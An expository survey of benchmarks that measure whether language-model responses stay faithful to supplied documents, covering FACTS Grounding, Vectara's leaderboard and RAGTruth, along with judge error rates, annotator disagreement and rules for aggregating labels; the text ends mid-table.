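# Benchmarks of faithfulness to supplied documents, and how far annotators agree on their labels

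## What it means for a response to be faithful to its source

Language models often have to answer from supplied material, such as a contract, a patient's record, a news article, or passages from a search system. That material is the source, and the text the model writes from it is the response. A response is faithful if the source supports every factual statement in it. Benchmarks of faithfulness measure how often models write faithful responses. Nearly all of them rely on annotators, people who read a response alongside its source and record a judgment, called a label. Annotators often disagree, which affects the benchmark scores.

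A hallucination is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support. Many writers instead use the word for a statement that is false about the world, and a statement can easily fit one definition but not the other. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hard-to-judge summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A model that summarizes the passage and writes that water is odorless has hallucinated in the first sense, even though its statement is true.

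### Supported, contradicted, or neither

A small invented source is enough to show most of the difficulties:

> The clinic opened in March 2019 with 12 beds. It closed for repairs in 2021 and reopened with 20.

Suppose that models have written five one-sentence responses about this clinic.

| Response | Relation to the source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 2019. | Supported | March 2019 falls in 2019. |
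| It opened with 20 beds. | Contradicted | It opened with 12; 20 is the number at reopening. |
| It is the largest in the district. | Unsupported | Nothing in the source compares it with other clinics. |
| It closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. | Needs outside knowledge | The source gives the year 2021 and no mention of a pandemic. |
| The repairs added eight beds. | Disputable inference | 20 minus 12 is eight, but the source does not tie the new beds to the repairs. |

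The vocabulary for the easy cases comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. A source entails a statement if nobody who accepts the source could reasonably reject the statement. It contradicts a statement if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise, the relation is usually called neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) presented 570,152 sentence pairs with these three labels. Even among the few examples printed in the paper, annotators sometimes disagreed. For "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three voted for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction.

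A faithfulness benchmark requires entailment or something close to it, so a statement fails if the source either contradicts it or leaves it open. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts both as failures. A wrong dose is a contradiction, and a clinical claim with no basis in the documents is an unsupported addition. Leaving something out or refusing to answer is neither, because it doesn't involve inventing anything.

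Under this definition, a model that wrote only "It opened in 2019" would be faithful, however little it told the reader. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) therefore argues that the share of supported claims is only half of what "faithfulness" should mean. In its tests on Formula One race data, the frontier model with the highest share of supported claims covered only 46% of the relevant facts. This is a good reason to distrust a score based only on supported claims, but a weaker reason to change the definition, since completeness is easier to discuss if it has its own name and measure.

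### Truth about the world, and truth about the model's reasoning

Suppose the source gives the clinic's opening date as March 2019, but the clinic actually opened in April 2019. The sentence "It opened in March 2019" is then faithful to the source even though it is false. Suppose also that the clinic is the largest in the district, but the source does not mention this. A sentence calling it the largest is unfaithful, despite being factually correct, because the claim is not in the source.

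A model can do well at answering from a supplied document and badly at answering factual questions from memory, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on both. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the documents and 57.1% from memory, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the documents and 30.7% from memory. The two tests use different questions, and the document test also marks down evasive answers, so the gap between one model's two scores means little. These differences don't so easily explain why o3 scored 26 points higher than Gemini from memory but 34 points lower on the documents.

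In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a short data sheet about a city neighbourhood and labelled every claim in their answers for both its source (the data sheet or the model's training) and its correctness. Checking correctness alone would not distinguish a model that used the sheet from one that ignored it and happened to be right. Each case also included a false premise that the data sheet refuted.

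A third use of "faithful", common in research on AI safety, has nothing to do with sources. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and researchers ask whether those steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls this process faithfulness and distinguishes it from context faithfulness, the relation between a step and the supplied text. If a model recalled the clinic's opening year from its training data but wrote "the source gives March 2019, so the answer is 2019", the sentence would be faithful to the source but misleading about how the model got the answer. If the model instead relied on a misreading of the source and wrote that misreading down, the step would be faithful to the process but not to the source.

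Pham and colleagues also found that a correct final answer is poor evidence that the reasoning steps are faithful. In their test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one step unsupported by the context still reached the right answer. They built the set from traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the figure applies to difficult cases, not to models' reasoning in general.

### Where the definitions came from

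Much of the present vocabulary comes from news summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators mark the unsupported words in five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles. Models wrote four of the summaries and the article's journalist wrote the fifth. Counting only words that all three annotators marked, 73% to 79% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles and freely added things they knew. Maynez and colleagues consider additions acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, but they found that over 90% of the models' additions from outside the article were wrong.

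The same paper divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, terms whose meanings have since changed. Maynez and colleagues distinguished the two by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, as when a model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when given an article that mentioned him and the mayoralty. An extrinsic one adds material that the source lacks. Later writers distinguished them by their logical relation to the source. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), following a survey by Ji and colleagues, calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source alone cannot verify it. Bao and colleagues further limit "extrinsic" to statements that are also not factual, and label true additions "benign".

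The clinic example shows that a sentence's label can depend on the definition used. "It opened with 20 beds" is intrinsic under every definition because it attaches a number from the source to the wrong event. "It closed during the COVID-19 pandemic" is extrinsic under the 2020 and 2022 definitions but benign under the 2024 one. If an annotator rejects "The repairs added eight beds" at all, it is intrinsic under the 2020 definition, because every element comes from the source, and extrinsic under the 2022 one, because the source does not contradict it. Counts of "intrinsic hallucinations" from different papers are not comparable unless the papers share a definition, so "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms.

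The same problem arises in knowledge-grounded dialogue, where a chatbot receives a passage, often from Wikipedia, and has to talk about its subject. *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the BEGIN benchmark, whose first version had 8,113 chatbot responses and five labels: entailment, contradiction, hallucination, off-topic and generic. In the development set, 32.2% of responses were labelled hallucinations and 0.6% contradictions, so these chatbots, built on the small models of the time, mostly went wrong by adding unsupported information. The labels overlapped badly, since by the annotators' answers 71% of the off-topic responses may also have contained unverifiable information. A later version of BEGIN reduced the labels to three (fully supported, containing unsupported information, and generic), and the second no longer distinguished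 between false statements, unverifiable statements and personal stories.

By 2021, each kind of task had its own instructions for annotators. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single definition for all of them, "attributable to identified sources". In the simplest case, a sentence *s* is attributable to the passages *P* that a system offers as evidence if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", interpreting *s* as of the time it is read. The time matters because the truth of some sentences, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", depends on when they are read.

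Most sentences in a response also depend on what came before them, so the full definition first replaces *s* with its explicature, a paraphrase that has the same meaning and can stand alone. For "It opened in 2019", the explicature is "The clinic opened in 2019". A sentence with no clear paraphrase is uninterpretable and fails before anyone consults the source. Annotators likewise decided whether they understood the response before they saw the source, because readers who can see the source tend to repair a vague sentence without noticing.

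The instructions required the source to support every detail of a statement, but told annotators to ignore whether the source itself was correct or trustworthy. If the source says the New York subway opened in 1904, "the subway was first opened in 1904" passes and "late 1904" fails. The district and pandemic sentences about the clinic fail by the same standard, since a strict reader cannot affirm that "according to the source, the clinic closed during the COVID-19 pandemic".

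The definition does not quite settle whether "The repairs added eight beds" is faithful. Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic over the source, and they give a similar example in which the running times of three films add up to 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy. They list it as difficult because the reader has to know which films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Pham and colleagues also count a valid deduction from the source as faithful. "The clinic reopened with eight more beds than it opened with" is such a deduction, but "The repairs added eight beds" also asserts a cause, and the clinic might have bought some of the beds in 2020. Many readers would still accept the claim about the repairs. The definition allows for this because real annotators are not the generic hearer and nobody has fixed the level of confidence.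 Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that cultural background and expertise will affect the judgements.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced a method that made faithfulness a concern well beyond research on summaries and chatbots. The system looks up passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The passages are meant to supply what the model didn't learn in training and correct what it learned wrongly. This works only if the model uses them, and Perez cites several studies in which models overrode supplied evidence with what they had learned in training.

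### Benchmarks for writers and benchmarks for detectors

Some benchmarks score the models that write responses. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by their share of acceptable responses to 1,719 requests. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and an instruction to use only that document. The paper takes its notion of support from Rashkin and colleagues.

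Other benchmarks, such as BEGIN, score detectors, which are programs that predict whether a response is faithful. BEGIN supplies a fixed set of chatbot responses with human labels and tests how well a detector reproduces those labels. Dziri and colleagues found that detectors at the time relied on shared wording. On average, they scored unsupported responses that copied phrases from the source higher than supported responses that paraphrased it.

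A detector benchmark needs human labels as its answer key. A benchmark that ranks writing models needs them too, because comparing each response with a reference answer written by a person is not a reliable test of faithfulness. The references are often unfaithful themselves. When Rashkin and colleagues had annotators check them, only 54% of the interpretable reference summaries in a well-known news collection were attributable to their articles, and only 16% of the reference replies were attributable in Wizard of Wikipedia, the set of conversations behind the first version of BEGIN. The people who wrote these references had never been told to stick to the source. Similarity to a reference is also a weak guide to faithfulness. In the BBC study, measures of word overlap with the reference correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.16 to 0.20, compared with 0.43 for a program that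 tested whether the source entailed the response.

At the scale of a leaderboard, a detector usually checks the responses against their sources. Jacovi and colleagues use LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to give a verdict, and chose the prompts by comparing verdicts with human labels on 402 responses. GPT-4o passed 98% of the responses that humans had labelled unfaithful with one prompt and 32% with another. Overall accuracy was similar (84% and 81%, respectively) because most of the responses were faithful, so a judge that passes nearly everything is usually right. The designers needed the human labels to know which prompt to use.

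*FaithBench* uses one set of labels, on 660 summaries by ten models, both to rank the models by how often they hallucinate and to grade hallucination detectors. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Bao and colleagues had picked summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so neither the ranking nor the detector scores hold for ordinary text.

Annotators' judgments therefore affect more than the examples they label. If annotators mark "The repairs added eight beds" as unfaithful, a detector that accepts the sentence loses a point, and designers may prefer one that rejects it. That detector then scores thousands of new responses that no annotator will see, and a model that often draws such inferences drops in the ranking. If most annotators had accepted the sentence, the same model might have kept its place.

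## How benchmarks score a model's faithfulness

Google's FACTS Grounding and Vectara's hallucination leaderboard both rank language models by how often their responses stick to a supplied document. Both use programs to judge the responses, and the choice of program greatly affects the scores. Two of Google's judges gave scores 19 points apart for the same set of responses from one model.

### FACTS Grounding

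Contractors wrote the 1,719 requests and took the documents from the web. One request asks how robots that wash skyscraper windows work and what they mean for human window washers. Another, with a legal analysis as the source, asks "What did the first circuit conclude?" The documents average 2,500 tokens, or about four pages, and the longest are 32,000 tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) classified 31.6% of the requests as fact finding and 29.7% as finding and summarizing.

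Jacovi and colleagues discarded requests that called for creative writing, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. This removed many cases where a model has to make a debatable inference, such as the one about the clinic's eight extra beds, though a model can still make one when the request doesn't require it. They published 860 examples and kept 859 private to make the leaderboard harder to game.

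In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge every response. The prompt for Gemini and GPT-4o tells the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. In the prompt's example, the source is "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. If a response contains even one unsupported or contradicted claim, the whole response counts as inaccurate, however long it is.

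A judge's score for a model is the percentage of the model's responses it accepts, and the model's overall score is the average across the judges. A response that two of the three judges accept earns two thirds of a point. The judges differed mostly in how strict they were. On the public examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-preview, and GPT-4o accepted 50%. The judges agreed more on how the models ranked. When Jacovi and colleagues combined the judges' separate rankings with a voting method, the order matched the one from the average scores. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because models tend to give their own responses higher scores, by 3.23% on average in this case.

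### How the judges compare with people

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each judge and measured agreement with the 402 human labels by macro-F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of responses given that label by the judge that humans also gave it, and recall (R) is the share of responses given that label by humans that the judge also gave it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P+R). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "faithful" and "unfaithful", so a judge that labels every response "faithful" scores badly even if most responses are faithful. The chosen combinations of judge and prompt scored between 69.7 and 71.5 out of 100.

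The error rates are easier to interpret. The table also includes the judges from the second version of the benchmark. Their error rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues published for a different set of 320 responses.

| Judge | Unfaithful responses accepted | Faithful responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 45% | 11% |
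| GPT-4o (first version) | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 32% | 27% |

Even the strictest judges accepted about a third of the responses that people had marked as unfaithful. These rates are rough because each test set contained only 50 to 70 unfaithful responses.

Two of the seven prompts differ mainly in that one tells the judge to be "very strict" and to treat anything without indisputable evidence as unsupported. With the stricter wording, the three judges accepted unfaithful responses less often, by 13 to 21 percentage points, but also rejected faithful ones more often, by 1 to 5.5 points. Editing one sentence in the prompt can therefore raise or lower the score of every model on a leaderboard, and only the human labels show which wording gives more accurate scores.

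### What changed in December 2025

The second version kept the prompts and documents but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, using slightly revised instructions. Both reached a macro-F1 of about 65, on a harder test set than the one behind the earlier figure of 70. On the new set, the old judges with the old instructions scored only 53 to 60, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 85% of the unfaithful responses.

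Scores were much lower under the second version of the benchmark than under the first. *FACTS Grounding*, a page on the benchmark-results site LLM Stats, gives first-version scores of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cheng and colleagues report second-version scores of 74.2% for Pro and 69.9% for Flash. Both versions used the same requests, so most of the drop probably comes from stricter grading, though the preview of Pro may have differed a little from the final model.

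The judges make errors, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% is not the share of its responses that are faithful. If the error rates in the table held for every model, a model that was always faithful would score 78, because one judge would accept 83% of its responses and the other 73%. A model that was never faithful would score 42. Scores would then span only 36 points, so a gap of 5 points between two models' scores would mean a gap of about 14 points in how often they were faithful. However, o3 scored 36.2 and o4-mini 29.3, both below the minimum of 42. Disqualified responses may explain some of this, but the judges' error rates probably also vary from model to model, in which case no single formula can convert scores into true rates of faithfulness.

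### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a company's own documents, has ranked models since 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Each model summarizes supplied articles, and a detector called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) scores each summary from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, no matter how far below. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that count as hallucinated.

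The original test set for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had about 1,000 articles. By August 2025, the leaderboard listed OpenAI's o3-mini-high with a hallucination rate of 0.8%, or about eight summaries. With so few errors, chance could move the rate half a percentage point up or down, so small differences among the best models meant very little. Vectara cited the clustering of models at the top as a reason for building a new test.

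The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classed 3,792 of them as low in complexity, such as a news story about panic attacks, and 3,939 as high, such as a passage from a chip manual about the pins that control start-up. The company keeps the articles private. It tells the model to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the original length.

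Hallucination rates were much higher on the new set. The best result, 3.3% from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was about four times o3-mini-high's rate on the old one. Models hallucinated more on the complex articles and generally on the longer ones, so the harder material explains at least part of the rise. Vectara also revised the instructions, which may explain some of the rest.

A third possibility is that HHEM makes more mistakes on long technical articles. Vectara's announcement doesn't compare HHEM with human labels on the new set, whereas FACTS reports how often its judges are wrong.

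### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, did poorly on Vectara's new articles. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was close to the leaders. The gap between it and R1, which comes from the same company, suggests that reasoning may hurt faithfulness, but V3.2 is also newer, which could explain its better score.

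Vectara reported this pattern without explaining it. A natural guess is that reasoning models draw more conclusions, which the instructions forbid. A reasoning model might work out that the clinic gained eight beds and put that in the summary, while a simpler model would just copy the two numbers.

Some of the FACTS results fit this guess. In the first version, o1-mini and o1-preview came last with 62.0% and 61.7%, nine points behind GPT-4o mini, a small model that does not reason. In the second, o3 and o4-mini came last, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, came first. GPT-5, another reasoning model, scored 69.6%, while GPT-4.1, which does not reason, scored 45.6%. These results would be hard to explain if reasoning in itself made models unfaithful. They suggest a cause specific to OpenAI's o-series more than reasoning in general, such as how the company trained those models or how they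 phrase their answers.

The old Vectara set also counts against the guess that reasoning harms faithfulness, since o3-mini-high is a reasoning model and had a hallucination rate of only 0.8%. Reasoning may do little harm on easy articles because they leave little to infer, or the detector may have missed some hallucinations. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 12.52% for the same model on a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge called FaithJudge, although that leaderboard also includes tasks other than summarization.

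Length could also matter, since a longer summary has more room for errors. Vectara records the average length of each model's summaries, so anyone with the data could check whether reasoning models still do worse than other models with equally long summaries. A better experiment would have one model summarize the same articles with reasoning on and off, and have people check a sample of the summaries. Until someone does that, Vectara's figures show only that several prominent reasoning models scored badly on this test.

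### When the source and the model's memory conflict

Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that the FACTS documents may have been in the models' training data, since they came from the web. They argue that the requests are new and that all the leading models trained on similar data. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but a correct answer about an ordinary document still doesn't show whether the model got it from the document or from its training data.

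A model might use the source for 60% of questions and answer the other 40% from memory, with 90% of its answers from memory being correct. On ordinary documents, it would give the right answer 96% of the time. If researchers rewrote the documents so that every answer differed from what the model remembers, it would give the answer in the source only 60% of the time, which is how often it uses the source.

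FaithEval, a benchmark from 2024, alters sources in this way and in two others:

| Context | Invented example | Faithful response |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the user asks where it is. | According to the passage, it is in Rome. |
| Contradictory | One passage says the clinic opened in March 2019, another says April. | The passages disagree. |
| Unanswerable | A passage describes the clinic but leaves out the opening date. | The passage does not give a date. |

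The usual method of grading can fail in the contradictory case, because a judge that looks for a supporting excerpt will find one for "The clinic opened in March 2019" and may miss the passage that says April. The unanswerable case tests whether a model can report that the source lacks an answer. Benchmarks like FACTS can rarely test this because they select requests that the document can answer.

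Counterfactual contexts are more controversial because they reward a model for repeating something false. Perez cites studies in which models overrode the supplied evidence and others in which they accepted fluent evidence that was wrong. A counterfactual test penalizes the first behavior, but a model that accepts any source can get full marks. This scoring makes sense for a model that reads contracts, where the document is the authority, but less sense for one that summarizes web search results. In that setting, I would not treat a high counterfactual score as a good sign without a separate test of how the model handles unreliable sources.

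Perez left the source unaltered and put the falsehood in the user's question. The data sheets covered neighbourhoods in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, and ordinary code computed every figure in advance, which gave Perez known values to check the models' numbers against. Perez tested sixteen configurations of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and ran each case ten times, since a model may resist a false premise on one run and accept it on the next. Resistance depended more on a model's family and generation than on its size. It was also partly separate from how well the model read the data sheet, so a model could report the figures correctly and still give in when the user contradicted them. Because it covered only three places, the study is better evidence that this failure occurs than of how common it is.

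### Scoring well by saying little

FACTS also checks whether each response addresses the request, because a response can stay faithful by leaving nearly everything out. For example, if a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a report full of statistics, a model might answer only that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges. That answer is faithful but useless, and judges count a response that doesn't address the request as inaccurate.

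The check is lenient. The first version disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed, because the designers wanted to remove only the worst responses. The judges were also not very accurate. On 450 responses with human labels, they were right 67% to 70% of the time, and the published error rates imply that always choosing the more common label would have been right 67% of the time. Disqualification lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and made the top two models swap places.

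*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* measured the problem more directly. It used timing data from 157 Formula One races to build 7,253 cases in which a model has to explain a decision, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. Because the data are structured, a program can list the facts that a good explanation should include: the number of stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyres and the finishing position. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the data support, and coverage (recall) is the share of the listed facts that the model states correctly. The F1 score combines the two.

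The study's headline figure, the 46% coverage of the most precise frontier model, belongs to Grok 4.3 answering in Portuguese. The other languages give a milder picture:

| Language | Most precise model | Precision | Coverage | Rank by F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 2nd of 6 |
| Spanish | Grok 4.3 | 0.901 | 0.710 | 2nd of 6 |
| Portuguese | Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 6th of 6 |

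In English, Grok covered 0.84 of the facts and had the best F1 score of the six models. In Portuguese, it led on precision by only 0.001, with 0.887 against 0.886 for GPT-5.5. The comparison used a sample of 207 cases, and a content filter blocked 71 of the English ones for Grok and DeepSeek. Still, ranking by precision and ranking by F1 score gave different orders in all three languages. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 was last by precision and third by F1 score. The fall from first to last happened in only one of the three languages.

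The coverage figures also call for some caution. An LLM extracted the claims from each response, and at one point failed extractions were counted as zero, which reversed a ranking until the author reran them. Grok made 8.9 claims per answer in English and 4.3 in Portuguese, at almost the same precision. Shorter answers could explain the difference, but so could remaining extraction failures. In another experiment, the author asked five models to state every fact they could support, and average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The author takes this as evidence that better prompts won't fix low coverage. A drop is an odd result when models are asked for more facts, so I would want someone to read the answers before relying on it.

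Precision can also miss invented claims, because the program checks only certain types of claim. One model added a driver's name and a story about the championship, neither of which was in the data it was given, and still got a perfect precision score.

The FACTS check on the request would probably not catch an answer that covered 46% of the relevant facts, since such an answer is incomplete but hardly evasive. FACTS cannot measure coverage because nobody has listed the relevant facts for each of its 1,719 requests. Such lists are possible outside motor racing, but people have to write them. For a companion benchmark of about 1,500 questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had annotators write down the essential facts for each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 at covering those facts (67.7% to 59.9%) but worse at avoiding contradictions (58.8% to 64.7%), a trade-off that a single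 score would have hidden.

### Current scores, and why the rankings differ

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second version of FACTS Grounding on December 9, 2025, with results for fifteen models. These are the scores that Cheng and colleagues published, after disqualifications:

| Model | FACTS Grounding, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
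| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points, so second, third and fourth place are effectively tied. Both judges belong to model families near the top of the table. Given the earlier finding that models score their own writing higher, the Gemini and GPT models may have a small advantage over Claude and Grok. That advantage would be around three points, which is too small to explain most of the gaps.

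Vectara's figures for its new set date from late 2025, so neither list includes models released in 2026. The lists differ most clearly on Gemini 3 Pro, which was in the group tied for second on FACTS but was not in Vectara's top 25.

A model may score differently on Google's FACTS and Vectara's benchmark partly because the tasks differ. FACTS asks for long answers to many kinds of request, while Vectara always asks for a short summary and forbids inference. A model that tends to explain and connect things may do well on FACTS and badly on Vectara's benchmark. The graders also differ, since Google uses general models that follow written instructions and Vectara uses a specialized detector with a fixed cut-off.

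Vectara and FACTS also treat refusals differently. Vectara leaves them out of the hallucination rate and separately reports how often each model answers, whereas FACTS counts a refusal as inaccurate if the judges agree that it doesn't address the request. If one model summarizes all of 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 80 of them, while another refuses the 200 hardest and hallucinates in 40 of the other 800, the second model is better by Vectara's method, with a rate of 5% against 8%. By the FACTS method, with perfect judges, the first model scores 92% and the second 76%.

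## From judgements of single sentences to one label per response

FACTS Grounding fails a response if even one claim in it lacks support, so applying this rule means checking every claim. Annotators can label the whole response, each sentence, or each atomic claim (a statement that makes a single point), or they can mark the words that are wrong. If they judge anything smaller than the response, the designers need a rule for combining the judgements into one label.

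### What annotators judge

Researchers who have people evaluate long summaries usually ask for one judgement of the whole text. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found only 44 in which people evaluated such summaries. In 37 of those, people judged each summary as a whole, and in six they judged smaller units.

Krishna and colleagues then compared the two methods on 120 summaries, with three annotators per summary for each method. Scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100 when annotators rated the whole summary, and 7.8 when they judged each clause and the researchers averaged the verdicts. Averaging may explain part of this difference, since one disputed clause barely changes an average of thirty verdicts. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

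Judging clauses is slow, especially at first. In one test, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds over all clauses, because they became familiar with the source. Krishna and colleagues found that checking a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries much the same as checking all of them. This shortcut works for a score averaged over clauses but not for the strict rule, because a response with one wrong clause would pass half the time.

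Sentences are easier to separate than clauses, but they can depend on their neighbours or contain several claims. For example, "The clinic opened in March 2019 with 20 beds" gives both a date and a number of beds, and the supplied document may support only one of them.

Atomic claims solve the second problem. *FActScore* (2023) scores a text by the percentage of its atomic facts that a knowledge source supports. It gives two example responses 66.7% and 10.0%, where an all-or-nothing score would give both zero. However, splitting a text into atomic facts creates many more items to check. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), a paragraph had 21 atomic facts on average, and annotators spent three to five minutes on each paragraph, at $2 per paragraph. That is 9 to 14 seconds per fact, which leaves little time to search for evidence. Splitting also adds work for automated checkers. *FaithLens*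 (2025) reports that it made detection somewhat more accurate but two to four times as expensive.

A language model usually splits the response into claims, and it can make mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims taken from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 made no sense alone, and the model had left out three others. *TriQua* (2026) reports that when VeriScore, a popular method, made claims stand alone, it sometimes added information that was not in the original text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that people cannot judge consistently whether a claim has "enough" context, and proposes counting missing context as a fault only if adding it would change the verdict.

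Splitting a response into claims loses the relations between them, even when the split is perfect. Suppose a model writes, "The clinic reopened with 20 beds. It then closed for repairs." The source supports both events, but they happened in the opposite order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 such test cases by having GPT-4o mini retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events rearranged. The FActScore method scored 50.5 at telling accurate summaries from rearranged ones, where guessing scores 50. The same model scored 64.2 when it judged the whole text at once, so it detected some of the errors that splitting had hidden.

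### RAGTruth and the marking of words

The most detailed labels show exactly which words are wrong. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models for *RAGTruth*. The models answered everyday questions from search passages, summarized news, or described restaurants and bars from structured data and reviews. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects were paid $25 an hour to mark every hallucinated span of words and sort the spans into four types.

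| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | The team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks | It bars "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

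"Conflict" and "baseless" correspond to contradicted and unsupported. The distinction between "evident" and "subtle" is less clear. Niu and colleagues' examples of subtle baseless information include a happy hour "available daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", though the quoted source gives no times for it. Invented hours seem at least as evident as an invented delivery service.

Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, partly because people can agree that a sentence is wrong without agreeing where the error begins. For example, one source says that 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. A model wrote "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the published label covers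 that whole phrase. An annotator could reasonably have marked only the numbers, or only "best". Omissions are even harder to mark because the response has no text to highlight where a word is missing, as when a source says that a drug is safe for adults and the response says only that it is safe.

Some labels depend on conventions that Niu and colleagues chose. They counted true information that was missing from the source as a hallucination, but tagged it so that users with a different definition can remove it. This tag applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 spans. Another tag covers empty fields in the restaurant data. If the field for outdoor seating was empty and the model wrote that there was none, annotators marked this as a hallucination, because an empty field means unknown.

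That convention affects GPT-4's results much more than GPT-3.5's. It accounts for 209 of the 354 spans that annotators marked in GPT-4's business descriptions, but only 69 of the 384 in GPT-3.5's. Slightly more of GPT-4's descriptions contained a hallucination (290 to 272). Without the spans attributed to empty fields, GPT-4 would have had fewer than half as many hallucinated spans as GPT-3.5 (145 to 315). Other researchers have since corrected some of RAGTruth's labels.

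Many users of RAGTruth discard most of this detail. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tests a detector on the question-answering part, counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked span. A response marked only for "cooked onions" therefore gets the same label as one that invents an airlift. The paper acknowledges that this rule ignores type and severity.

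### The minimum and the mean

The any-span rule is a version of the strict rule. If a response has *M* units and each gets a label *s* of 1 (supported) or 0 (not supported), the strict rule takes the minimum, min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ), so a single 0 makes the response unfaithful. The main alternative is the mean, (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₘ)/*M*, which gives partial credit.

| Sentence about the clinic | Label |
|---|---|
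| It opened in March 2019. | 1 |
| It opened with 20 beds. | 0 |
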